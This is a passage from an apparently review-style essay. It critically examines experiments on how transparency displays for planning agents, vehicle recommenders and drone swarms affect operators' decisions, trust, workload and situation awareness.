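| Reasons | A text box and a pie chart, with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage | The weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and a sentence on each plan |
| Predictions | No separate step | The projected success of each plan on those four factors, and a sentence on what to expect |
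| Uncertainty | A see-through wedge, a see-through vehicle icon and a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | A sentence on what the agent did not know, and another on what it assumed instead |

The first experiment compared a basic display, which showed only the plan, with a reasons display and an uncertainty display, each of which added information to the one before. The uncertainty display is hard to classify because *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the added information as predictions that included uncertainty, but all of Bhaskara's examples concern uncertainty. Operators may have learned little about what the agent expected to happen beyond the fact that it was unsure.

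### Better decisions in the first experiment

Each participant completed eight missions with each display, five with good recommendations and three with bad ones. Bhaskara reports that participants correctly accepted 87% of good recommendations with the reasons display and 89% with the uncertainty display, and correctly rejected 67% and 81% of bad ones. Adding reasons to the basic display had raised correct acceptance by 11 points and correct rejection by 12, so the rates with the basic display were about 76% and 55%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these rates and the five-to-three split.

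| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Plan A accepted overall | Correct decisions out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 76% | 55% | 64% | 5.5 |
| Reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 6.9 |

An operator who accepted Plan A every time would have made five correct decisions out of eight. Operators' own judgement added only about half a correct decision to that with the basic display, and almost two with the uncertainty display. This is a large practical difference, although three bad recommendations per display are too few to say much about any one person.

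Adding reasons significantly improved both rates, while adding uncertainty improved only correct rejection. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information encouraged operators to question the agent and reject its wrong recommendations. But if operators had only become warier, they would also have rejected more of the good plans. They did not, so they must also have had some way of telling which recommendations to doubt.

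Operators may have combined the agent's stated doubts with the messages they had read, as the designers would hope. But if the see-through icons were more common or more noticeable when Plan A was wrong, operators could also have learned to reject plans with these icons without understanding either plan. Researchers could rule this out by marking uncertainty equally often on good and bad recommendations.

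### Why the trust questionnaire could not show calibration

Operators accepted the agent's recommendations about equally often with all three displays, but they were better at separating good recommendations from bad ones when the display included reasons or uncertainty. With the basic display, they accepted 76% of the good recommendations and 45% of the bad ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. The gap grew to 54 points with reasons and 70 points with uncertainty. Overall acceptance rates do not show this difference. They were 64%, 67% and 63% with the three displays, all close to the 62.5% of missions in which the agent was right, so reliance looks almost perfectly calibrated with each display.

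Mercado and colleagues also measured trust with a questionnaire. For different stages of the agent's work, participants rated items from 1 to 7, such as whether the system is deceptive when it suggests or makes decisions. Trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between displays, which the researchers had expected because that information was always accurate. Participants trusted the agent's decision-making more with the uncertainty display than with the basic one, while trust with the reasons display did not differ significantly from either.

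If a display had led operators to accept every plan, it might have raised the trust score just as much, but operators might have made fewer correct decisions than with the basic display.

It is not clear that trust should have risen. The agent was equally reliable with every display, so operators who took trust to mean how often the agent is right had no reason to change their ratings. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that operators come to trust an agent's ability to know its own limitations. This would be a good reason for a higher rating, since an agent is safer to rely on when its weak points are visible, but the trust items did not directly measure trust in that ability.

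The value of better discrimination also depends on how often the agent is right. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding the agent helps only when operators reject more bad plans than good ones. With the uncertainty display, operators wrongly rejected 11% of good plans and caught 81% of bad ones. If *r* is the share of recommendations that are right, their judgement beats automatic acceptance when 0.11*r* is less than 0.81(1 − *r*), that is, when the agent is right less than about 88% of the time. For the basic display, the threshold is about 70%.

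Those thresholds hold only if the rates stay fixed as the agent improves, which is doubtful. An agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight gives operators frequent reminders to check it. If the agent were wrong only once in fifty missions, operators might override fewer good plans, but they might also stop looking for bad ones. No condition in the experiment can show how much of the gain would remain with a more reliable agent.

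### No measured cost in time or effort

Operators took no longer to choose with the fuller displays. Their NASA-TLX ratings did not rise, and neither did the objective measures of workload. Operators also rated the reasons and uncertainty displays as more usable than the basic one on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire. Mercado and colleagues contrast these results with earlier research in which transparency had improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses.

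The response times are more informative than the workload ratings, because they cover the decision itself, while participants rated their workload only after a block of eight missions. Decisions improved while response times stayed about the same, so operators do not seem to have become more accurate by deliberating longer.

### Separating uncertainty from predictions

*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the redesigned screen with an experiment, a focus group and flash testing, in which people see a screen briefly and then report what they noticed. The redesign moved most of the agent's information from the map area to a separate panel below it and replaced the pie chart with text and sliding bars. In the experiment, the least transparent display already included reasons, the next added predictions, and the last added uncertainty. This split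 the step that the first experiment had left unclear into two.

Performance was again highest with the most information. Operators accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones with the uncertainty display than with the reasons display, and both differences were significant. But the uncertainty display added both predictions and uncertainty, so this comparison cannot show whether one of them improved the decisions or operators needed both. The experiment had the displays needed to isolate uncertainty, but the first experiment still provides clearer evidence for its effect, because correct rejection rose there by 14 points in a single step.

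The published descriptions of the design also disagree. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, list three conditions: basic information, basic information with reasons, and both with uncertainty. In that list, predictions are not a separate step, and the lowest condition has no reasons. The main results match those of the second experiment (better decisions, slower responses and no significant rise in workload), so the 2020 article probably reports the same data. If its list of conditions is accurate, the experiment did not separate uncertainty from predictions.

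Operators rated the uncertainty display lowest for usability and the predictions display highest. Bhaskara points out that the 2016 paper does not give the statistics behind this ranking. Usability differed significantly across the displays overall, but that does not establish that each display differed from the next in the ranking. Stowers and colleagues say only that usability "appeared to decrease" when the display showed uncertainty, while performance and reliance on key parts of the interface increased.

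Operators trusted the agent's analysis most with the uncertainty display, but its suggestions most with the predictions display. These ratings are compatible, because an operator who reads that the agent has assumed a quick search may conclude that its analysis is thorough but its plan is shaky. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarises similar results from two studies, in which trust rose with transparency up to a point but did not rise further when the interface showed uncertainty. When an agent is wrong in three missions out of eight, the lack of a further rise in trust is hardly a failure of the display.

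The predictions display had the best usability scores, but operators made the best decisions with the uncertainty display. Decision quality should count for more than usability when defending a base, although an interface that operators dislike may lose its advantage if they learn to ignore part of it.

### Why responses slowed in one experiment and not the other

In the second experiment, operators took significantly longer to decide with the uncertainty display than with the reasons display. Stowers and colleagues attribute the delay, which they call small, to the additional information operators had to process. Whether the delay is small depends on the mission. If a decision takes five seconds longer, a boat travelling at 10 metres per second covers another 50 metres, which matters far more when the boat is about to reach the harbour than when it is three kilometres away.

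The two experiments may disagree because they started from different displays. The first started with a display that gave no reasons, so operators had to infer the agent's logic, and adding reasons could have saved them some of that time. In the second, operators had the reasons from the start, and the additions gave them more to read without sparing them that inference. This explanation is incomplete because the first experiment also found no significant slowing from its reasons display to its uncertainty display, a step that should have added reading time too.

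The amount of text may explain the rest. The first experiment sometimes showed uncertainty with only one line of text and a change in the opacity of two graphics. In the second, the uncertainty display added four things to the reasons display, which were projected scores, a statement of what to expect, a statement of what was unknown, and the agent's assumption about it. Operators also had to look back and forth between the map and the panel below it, although the researchers changed the vehicle icons on the map to match. These differences could also explain the usability ratings, because a see-through wedge shows uncertainty on a graphic the operator is already reading, while extra sentences in a panel give the operator more to read.

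The difference between the two results could also be due to chance. Only one experiment found a significant slowing, but that does not show that the true effects differ, because the first display might have slowed operators too little for its experiment to detect. A direct test would keep the information constant and vary only the layout, then keep the layout constant and vary only the starting display. Without such a test, the two experiments do not establish whether uncertainty information generally slows people down.

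### Decisions are indirect evidence of awareness

Neither experiment used probes to measure situation awareness. Bhaskara's review records no such measure for Mercado and colleagues or for the 2016 paper by Stowers and colleagues, and the 2020 article lists its outcomes as performance, response time, workload and trust calibration. The experiments with the planning agent are the laboratory's best evidence that transparency improves decisions, but they don't directly show that it improves awareness.

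It is reasonable to infer better situation awareness from more correct decisions. Plan A was wrong because the agent lacked a piece of information. To reject it for the right reason, an operator had to notice the relevant message, remember it and see how it changed the merits of the plan. These steps involve perception, comprehension and often some projection. If more operators reached the right answer with the fuller displays, more of them presumably completed those steps.

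An operator can also reach the same answer in other ways, including by luck. A simple model that allows for guessing assumes that she knows which plan is better in a share *k* of missions, and that in the rest she accepts Plan A at a fixed rate, whether or not it is good. Then *k* equals the rate at which she accepts Plan A when it is good minus the rate at which she accepts it when it is bad. For the first experiment, the model estimates *k* at 31% with the basic display, 54% with reasons and 70% with uncertainty.

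On this model, guessing cannot explain the improvement, but knowing which plan is better requires much less than situation awareness. An operator counts as knowing whether she understood that fog would slow the boat or had only learned that a faint wedge usually means trouble and could not have said where any of the vehicles were. The display may also have reduced how much she had to work out herself, by setting out a comparison that she could use once and forget. She would then make a good decision in that mission but be poorly prepared if the fog lifted and the agent stopped making recommendations.

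Operators could have made better decisions while being less aware of the overall situation. Those who focused more on the agent's panel might have missed a drifting vehicle or a message about the next mission, and researchers could not detect this from the choice between Plan A and Plan B. A SAGAT-style freeze just after the choice could have tested for it with questions that operators could answer using any of the displays, such as which vehicles were still free, what the commander had asked for and what would happen to the plan if the weather changed.

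## Follow-up experiments on vehicle selection, time pressure and stated confidence

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has since tested the choice between Plan A and Plan B on more than 600 people, most of them students, in consultation with Australian defence researchers. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an early experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles, by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues in 2021. With a more transparent display, people agreed with the agent more, rejected less of its wrong advice, and became worse at telling good advice from bad. Mercado and colleagues had found the opposite for the same kind of decision, which left a disagreement for the later experiments to resolve.

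### A Recommender that shows its sums

In most of the later experiments, the participant sees a map with two vehicles and a search area, and must send the better vehicle. Each vehicle has three scores, for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and lower is better. Each mission gives the three scores different weights. The map also shows four conditions, such as rain or traffic, and the number each one adds to or subtracts from a score. Only conditions on a vehicle's path affect its scores. An agent called the Recommender labels its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B. After each mission, the participant learns which was right.

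Suppose fuel carries 80% of the weight. An aircraft would use 30 units and a boat 35, but a storm on the aircraft's path adds 10, so the boat is better. The Recommender leaves out the storm and recommends the aircraft. The low-transparency display shows the participant only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. The high-transparency display adds a bar for each vehicle, with a symbol for every condition the Recommender counted and the amount it added or subtracted. The aircraft's bar shows 30 with no storm symbol, so a participant who compares it with the map can spot the omission. But the display also labels the aircraft "better" on fuel and outlines its bar in green.

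This error is in the agent's displayed reasoning, and the map shows everything needed for the right answer, whereas the planning agent's errors came from missing information. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into some correct recommendations, so that participants could not simply choose Plan B whenever they found an error.

### Most of the gain comes from accepting right advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 131 students 100 missions with each display. The Recommender was right in 75 of every 100 missions, and students had up to 25 seconds to decide. About half of the students also saw the Recommender's stated confidence. The table covers the 64 who did not. The row for correct choices is calculated from the two rates above it.

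| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct choices per 100 missions | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

With the fuller display, participants made almost five more correct choices per 100 missions, nearly all because they accepted correct advice more often. How often they rejected wrong advice did not change detectably. They also decided slightly faster and found the work slightly easier.

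Two separate changes could lie behind these rates, and the researchers used signal detection theory to tell them apart. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well a person distinguishes good advice from bad. Bias (*c*) is how ready she is to agree whatever the advice, with negative values meaning a lean towards agreement. If *H* is the share of right advice she accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice she accepts, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

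*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

With the fuller display, students became better at telling right advice from wrong (sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18) and more inclined to accept advice of either kind (bias moved from −0.23 to −0.40). The two changes roughly cancelled out on wrong advice, because the first alone would have led students to reject more of it and the second alone would have led them to accept more.

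*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) cites a computational model by Luke Strickland and colleagues that may help explain the tendency to agree with recommendations. In the model, people inhibit decisions that disagree with a recommendation. A choice is like a race between two counters, one for each vehicle. Evidence from the map pushes both counters up, and the person chooses whichever vehicle's counter reaches a threshold first. If the advice is to send the aircraft, inhibition slows the boat's counter. The boat can still win, but it needs stronger evidence or more time.

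The high-transparency display might strengthen this effect, because every "better" label and green outline reinforces the Recommender's choice, even when it is wrong. The visible sums would then help a careful reader catch mistakes, while the labels would make her more likely to accept them. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by showing the sums without the labels and outlines.

### When the Recommender is wrong more or less often

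The planning agent experiments left unclear whether operators would keep catching errors if the agent rarely made any. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues come closest to answering this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). They divided 193 people into four groups, each with one of two displays and a Recommender whose advice was correct in either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. The medium-transparency display showed the Recommender's final scores, and the high-transparency display also showed how it had calculated them.

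With the high display, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable agent but only 65% from the more reliable one. The medium display did no better with the more reliable agent, as people rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations. The researchers suggest that people checked the displayed reasoning less when the agent was usually right. The evidence for this is thin because, although the 11-point drop was significant in a planned comparison, the overall tests found no effect of reliability on rejection and no interaction with the display. The more reliable agent also gave wrong advice in at most 12 missions per person.

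Gegoff and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion about right advice, that transparency eliminated the disuse of an unreliable agent. Hit rates were lower for the less reliable agent with the medium display, but did not differ significantly between agents with the high display. But to score a hit, participants had to both accept the right plan and say correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who accepted a good plan but overlooked a harmless error in it therefore scored a miss, even though she had not rejected the advice. The less reliable agent probably made more of these harmless errors. The result shows that the fuller display helped people use and assess an unreliable agent, but not how much of the improvement came from less disuse.

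The high display had no measured drawback in this experiment. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with the high display and 18.0 with the medium display, and NASA-TLX workload scores were 53.0 and 57.6, respectively. Trust depended on the agent's reliability and not on the display, which makes sense because participants had seen the outcome of every mission.

### Less time, a second task and costlier mistakes

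Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Twelve seconds is tight, since students in the confidence experiment took about 11 on average to decide correctly even with the longer limit. The shorter limit lowered accuracy and raised workload. The fuller display improved accuracy, and participants rated it more usable and trusted the Recommender more, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

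The full display therefore still seems to improve accuracy under a 12-second limit, but a hurried operator using it can still expect to do worse than an unhurried one. Here too, the improvement came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. The experiment did not test limits of three or four seconds, when an operator might not get to the graph at all.

Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) found a similar result when they added a second task that the Recommender did not help with. The fuller display improved accuracy with no measured increase in time or workload, but it did not offset the second task's negative effects.

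Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied how much money a wrong decision cost. Participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. When more was at stake, they checked more often, rejected more wrong advice and reported higher workload. The fuller display did not improve accuracy or change workload, but participants used the calculator less when they had it, and they took longer over high-risk decisions only when they did not.

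Loft and colleagues count the drop in checking as a benefit. It may have been one in this experiment, since it saved money without a detected loss of accuracy. But reading an agent's calculations is a weaker check than redoing them. If the agent has left out the storm, the bars on the screen will still add up, and the operator will find the mistake only by going back to the map. An operator who has stopped using the calculator because the reasoning looks complete could do well for a long time and then miss this kind of error.

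### What a confidence label can do

A few words about how sure the agent is take up much less of the screen than displayed sums, so it would be convenient if they served the same purpose. The other 67 students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues saw on every mission that the Recommender was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 60% and 90%. The labels were accurate, since in each block of 100 missions the Recommender was right in 30 of the 50 it was somewhat confident about and 45 of the 50 it was highly confident about.

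Overall, the labels made no detectable difference. Students with labels accepted 89% of right advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without them. But the students who had labels clearly used them, as the table shows. Its figures are averaged over the two displays, and the last two rows are calculated.

| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
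| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Choices that were correct | 82% | 88% |
| Correct if students had always accepted | 60% | 90% |

Students agreed more readily when stated confidence was higher, with bias moving from −0.23 to −0.53, but their sensitivity was about the same (1.87 at lower confidence and 1.80 at higher). Displaying the sums also made students more agreeable, but it raised their sensitivity too. A confidence label is therefore a poor substitute for displayed reasoning, at least in this task. The two did not work better together either. The researchers had expected low confidence to prompt students to study the sums more closely and judge better. Students did take longer on those missions, but their sensitivity did not improve, even when the sums were on the screen.

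The calculated rows suggest why the labels could help so little. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so the label alone never justified choosing Plan B. Students could use it only to decide when to check the advice. If they had accepted all the advice on highly confident missions without checking it, and judged the other missions as before, their overall accuracy would have risen only from about 85% to 86%. Because the possible gain was so small, the null result is weak evidence about confidence labels in general.

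A confidence label can do more when low confidence means the agent is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Some pilots rejected all of that advice, including the advice that was right, and this improved their accuracy overall.

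The uncertainty information in the planning agent experiments was also more specific. An operator warned about fog knows what to check, whereas "somewhat confident" doesn't identify the source of the doubt. This may be why Mercado and colleagues saw correct rejections rise when they added uncertainty information, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

The labels were also accurate, which makes them look more useful than they might be in practice. A real agent that has overlooked a storm has no reason to lower its confidence, so it might be highly confident precisely when it lacks information. Students rejected wrong advice 10 percentage points less often when the label said "highly confident", and an overconfident agent would put that label on wrong advice more often.

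### Asking for the reasons, and a smaller gain than expected

People might read the sums more carefully if they had asked to see them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. When students could choose, they asked for the fuller display on only 39% and 43% of missions, although it took no extra time. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they thought were difficult, but not when a mistake would cost more money. Having the choice did not improve accuracy compared with always having the fuller display, and in the first experiment it raised workload.

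In the first experiment's comparison of the two fixed displays, students again accepted more correct advice with the fuller display (92% compared with 88%) and were more inclined to agree overall, but they were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The researchers had recruited enough people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as in their earlier work. They suspected that the procedure was responsible, because students had previewed each mission and the two displays had alternated unpredictably. The second experiment removed both features, but the paper still concludes that the fuller display did not improve accuracy.

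Two failures to find the effect with adequate samples suggest that the earlier experiments overestimated it. In the paper's aggregated analysis of the group's experiments, however, fuller displays improved accuracy, shortened decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. The benefit is probably real on average but small enough that a single experiment can easily miss it.

### Half an explanation can cost more than none

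All the comparisons so far were between a display that showed more of the Recommender's reasoning and one that showed less. Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, with 142 students, also included a group who saw none of it. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. The table shows averages across both sets of missions.

| Display | Time for a correct decision | NASA-TLX (0 to 100) |
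| --- | --- | --- |
| No added information | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Final scores only | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| Final scores and how the system calculated them | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

Final scores alone seem to have required the most time and effort of the three. A student who sees a fuel score of 30 for the aircraft must redo the sum to find out whether the system counted the storm, while the full display spares her most of that work. But only the two groups with added information had to say after each mission whether it was accurate, and that task may account for some of their additional time and effort.

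Whether transparency appears to save time therefore depends on the baseline. In this experiment and the one from 2023, participants were faster with the full display than with final scores alone. They took about a second and a half longer with it than with no added information, and the workload scores were close. This is a reason for caution about reports that transparency reduces workload, since some may only show that a complete explanation is easier to use than an incomplete one.

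When students had recommendations, they chose the right vehicle more often with added information than without it, but the information made no significant difference when they had no recommendations. The researchers conclude that the information helped only alongside recommendations, but the interaction between information and recommendations, which would establish this, was not significant (p = 0.28).

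None of these experiments reports an awareness probe, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft say they did not measure situation awareness. The closest measure is the question about whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Students can answer it with either of the fuller displays, but they must compare the agent's scores with the map, so it tests whether they understand what the agent got wrong. In 2025, students answered correctly 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, a small but significant difference. The full display gave no detectable advantage over final scores alone, though accuracy was so high that there was little room for one. The question also covers only the agent's arithmetic, so a student could answer it correctly every time without knowing what the mission was for or what would happen to the vehicle she sent.

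## Supervising several drones or a swarm

In the experiments with the Recommender, a participant sent one vehicle and moved on to the next mission. An operator who supervises several drones in flight has to keep checking each one, and may miss a change in one while looking at another. A display that shows which drone needs help, and why, could spare her much of that checking. But an explanation that takes two seconds to read for one drone takes 12 seconds for six, and by then the first may be out of date.

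### Drones that state what they can do

Some of the most favourable results come from Ting Chen (not the Chen of the SAT model), who worked at Queensland University of Technology with Telecom Bretagne in France. Participants supervised a mixed group of drones, steered them away from hazards by hand, and marked items of interest in a target area. The more transparent displays showed what each drone could do by itself.

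Van de Merwe and colleagues describe two transparency displays for drones. One showed a drone's previous, present and projected flight path. The other showed text messages from the drone, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Both were associated with better situation awareness and lower workload on the NASA-TLX. They also report faster evasive manoeuvres and more items found in the search task.

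The first of the two papers, *The effect of autonomy transparency in human-robot interactions* (2014), is a self-described preliminary study. Its abstract reports that average workload fell significantly and average awareness rose significantly, but it doesn't give the size of either change, the number of participants or the awareness measure. The review says that participants "reported" better awareness, which suggests a self-rating, but the review uses the same verb for a SAGAT result elsewhere. This makes the gain hard to interpret, because correct answers to probes would be much stronger evidence than high self-ratings.

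The second paper, *Increasing Autonomy Transparency through capability communication in multiple heterogeneous UAV management* (Chen, Campbell and colleagues, 2015), tested the text messages. Workload fell and awareness rose again, performance improved, and participants rated the drones as more competent, predictable and reliable.

The two papers probably report different comparisons, because the 2015 paper is about text and the 2014 paper seems to be about the drawn flight paths, but they could still share participants or a baseline condition. The same group published another experiment in May 2014, *Management of multiple heterogeneous UAVs using capability and autonomy visualisation* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2014). The project's doctoral thesis, *Management of multiple heterogeneous unmanned aerial vehicles through capability transparency* (Chen, 2016), refers to numerous trials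 in both countries. It is safest to treat all this as one research programme with a consistent result, not several independent confirmations.

These messages might reduce workload because the operator can read what each drone can do, instead of having to remember it or find out by watching. For example, one drone may be able to follow a route but not hold its altitude, while another can do both.

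However, the message both discloses a capability ("I can follow my flight path") and tells the operator what to do next ("please control my altitude and speed"). A drone that sent only the request would reveal less about itself but might save the operator nearly as much effort. To attribute the gain to transparency, researchers would need to compare the full message with the request alone.

### When probes and self-ratings disagree

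Roth and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that helps a helicopter crew direct drones. Participants checked whether the agent's proposals for a drone mission violated constraints they already knew. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the fuller display added symbols for the agent's reasoning (such as the events that justified its intervention), its projected outcomes and its uncertainty. Awareness of mission planning and system management improved on SAGAT, the test with factual probes, but not on SART, the self-rating questionnaire.

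If SART mainly measures confidence, as the review suggests, people may have learned more from the display without feeling better informed. Suppose a mission involves 12 relevant facts. With the basic display, an operator realises that eight of them exist and knows six. With the fuller display, she realises that all 12 exist and knows nine. Her score on probes about all 12 rises from 50% to 75%. But in both cases she feels she knows three quarters of what there is to know, so she gives herself the same rating.

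The way researchers calculate SART scores offers a second explanation. The ten-item version asks about three things: how much attention the situation demands (*D*), how much attention the operator has to give it (*S*), and how well she understands it (*U*). The score is

SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

Suppose an operator's ratings with the basic display add up to *U* = 12, *D* = 11 and *S* = 17, for a score of 18. The fuller display improves her understanding, raising *U* to 15, but the extra symbols make the situation seem more demanding, raising *D* to 14. Her score is still 18 because the formula subtracts the increase in demand from the increase in understanding. Researchers could detect this by reporting the three parts separately.

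Neither explanation shows that the SAGAT scores were accurate. Some of the probes may have depended on the display. And if an operator could now name the event behind a proposal but was no better at judging the mission, she would be right to keep her self-rating the same.

It is also possible that SART missed a similar gain because its scores vary more from person to person, in which case the two measures did not disagree. To show that they did, researchers would have to put both changes on a common scale and test the difference between them.

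The other results give some support to SAGAT. Participants evaluated the proposals faster with the fuller display, and their workload did not change. Just memorising more symbols for the test would not obviously have helped them find violations sooner. However, the symbols may have made them faster by pointing them to the relevant constraint, which does not require a good grasp of the mission.

Roth and colleagues found that operators knew more than they thought. This is the safer direction for the measures to disagree, because these operators may waste time checking things they have already understood, while operators who overestimate their knowledge may not check at all. The result also means that an unchanged SART score in another experiment is poor evidence that a display failed to inform operators.

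### More agents and different kinds of agent

The SART formula matters especially for *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which measured awareness only with SART. Participants worked with two kinds of agent. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a search, and the other kept a ship on a set path while the participant watched four readings for trouble.

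In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates handled agents either one at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks. Handling two at once raised the average NASA-TLX score from 40 to 48 and lowered the average SART score from 25 to 17. With two at once, SART scores were lower for a mixed pair (15) than for two agents of the same kind (18), but mixing types made no significant difference to SART scores when participants handled one agent at a time. Mixing types raised workload slightly overall.

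Xu and colleagues conclude that a second agent reduces situation awareness. That is plausible, but a second agent also demands more attention, and SART subtracts demand from its score. The score would fall even if participants understood each agent as well as before. Factual probes about both agents could have shown whether understanding also fell.

The second experiment tested transparency with 22 undergraduates, who each used a basic display and a fuller one. The basic display corresponded to SAT level 1, and the fuller one was meant to add the agent's reasoning. The table averages the published results for same-type and mixed-type agents.

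| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA-TLX workload | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| SART | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Self-rated loss of track of the agents | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Correct responses | 75% | 82% |

All four differences were significant. The gain in accuracy is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on how participants felt. The rise in SART and the fall in workload may partly reflect the same effect, since a participant who found the task less demanding would score higher on SART and lower on workload. Xu and colleagues report only total SART scores, so the five-point gain could come from better understanding, lower demand or more spare attention.

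The fuller display also did more than expose the agents' reasoning. For the vehicle agent, it showed how the agent had calculated two of its scores. This is transparency in the usual sense, but it mainly saved participants arithmetic, since they had the formulas in both conditions. For the ship agent, the basic display only flagged abnormal values, while the fuller display analysed them further to help with diagnosis. This analysis may have done part of the participants' task for them, because they had to choose one of five responses, from "OK" to "Full takeover", according to how many of the four readings were changing abnormally or had crossed a limit.

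Accuracy on the ship task could therefore have improved because more of the task was automated, rather than because participants understood the automation better. If the analysis were wrong, a participant who had come to rely on it might do worse than one who had always counted the abnormal readings herself. The published accuracy figures combine the two agents, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from each.

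Practice may also have affected the results. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they varied the order in which participants used the displays. Participants who used the fuller display later would probably have found the task easier simply because they had practiced it more.

The experiments also don't show whether transparency offsets the burden of an added agent, which is the question that matters most to someone who wants one operator to oversee more agents. The first experiment varied the number of agents but not transparency, and the second varied transparency but not the number. In the second, transparency helped about as much with mixed agents as with same-type agents, so there is no sign that it helps more when agents are harder to tell apart. To find out whether it helps more when there are more agents, researchers would have to vary transparency and the number of agents in the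 same experiment.

### Drawing every member or the whole group

An operator cannot read about each of hundreds of drones, and even seeing all their positions may be too much. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of displaying a collective, a large set of simple robots that decide together, much as a bee colony chooses a new hive. The individual display drew every robot, while the abstract display represented each collective as a whole.

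One operator supervised four collectives of 200 simulated drones each. The drones searched an urban area of about two square kilometres and returned to their hub to report the sites they had found and the quality of each. Each collective had to pick the best site within 500 metres, move its hub there, and then repeat the process. The operator could influence the choices and had to stop two collectives from moving to the same site.

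A collective of 200 drones was close to a decision when an estimated 30% of them, or 60 drones, had identified the best site. An operator watching 200 moving dots would find it hard to tell whether 40 or 60 of them supported a site, but that difference determines how much time she has left to step in. A display of the group as a whole can show her the level of support and leave out the positions of individual drones, which she doesn't need.

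Roundtree and colleagues found that teams of people and collectives performed better with the abstract display. Operators with different abilities also performed about equally well with it, which is useful because an employer can't always choose operators who are good at following many moving objects. The researchers concluded that it provided better transparency.

This conclusion depends on how Roundtree and colleagues define transparency. In the SAT experiments, a display is more transparent if it shows more about the agent, and researchers then test whether people do better with it. Roundtree and colleagues judged transparency partly by usability, operators' comprehension and how well the human and the collective performed together. Because better performance is one reason they call a display transparent, it cannot also be evidence that transparency improves performance. The abstract display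 actually showed less information, because it left out the individual drones.

The result still suggests that an operator may gain more from a display that summarizes information at the level where she makes decisions than from one that shows everything one level below. The SAT levels do not capture this difference. A map of 800 drones and a display of four group icons could both count as level 1, since both show the agents' current state.

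Later that year, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, crossed the two displays with two decision algorithms, one designed for this kind of choice and a simpler baseline, to test whether the best display and the best algorithm from earlier work would also work best together. No combination was best overall. Awareness and workload varied with the algorithm, the display and the subscale, so a designer who looked at only one measure could have chosen a different combination. The second study expands on the analyses of the first, so the two should not count as independent tests of the abstract display.

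The drones' algorithm may matter as much as the operator's display. An earlier evaluation, summarised in the September paper, compared two algorithms on drones without an operator. One considered only the value of a site, while the other also corrected for bias from the environment. The second was slower but 57% more accurate on hard decisions, and it needed less intervention when there was an operator. If a collective usually makes good choices by itself, its operator can get a good result with less understanding of it, so strong team performance is weak evidence of her awareness.

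Other swarm experiments that Roundtree and colleagues review do not consistently favour summaries. Operators who had to send a swarm to one place and avoid others did worse with abstract displays than with displays of every member. In another experiment, people had to predict what a swarm would do next. They predicted its spatial properties most accurately when they saw the full swarm or a single ellipse around it, and less accurately when they saw only selected leaders.

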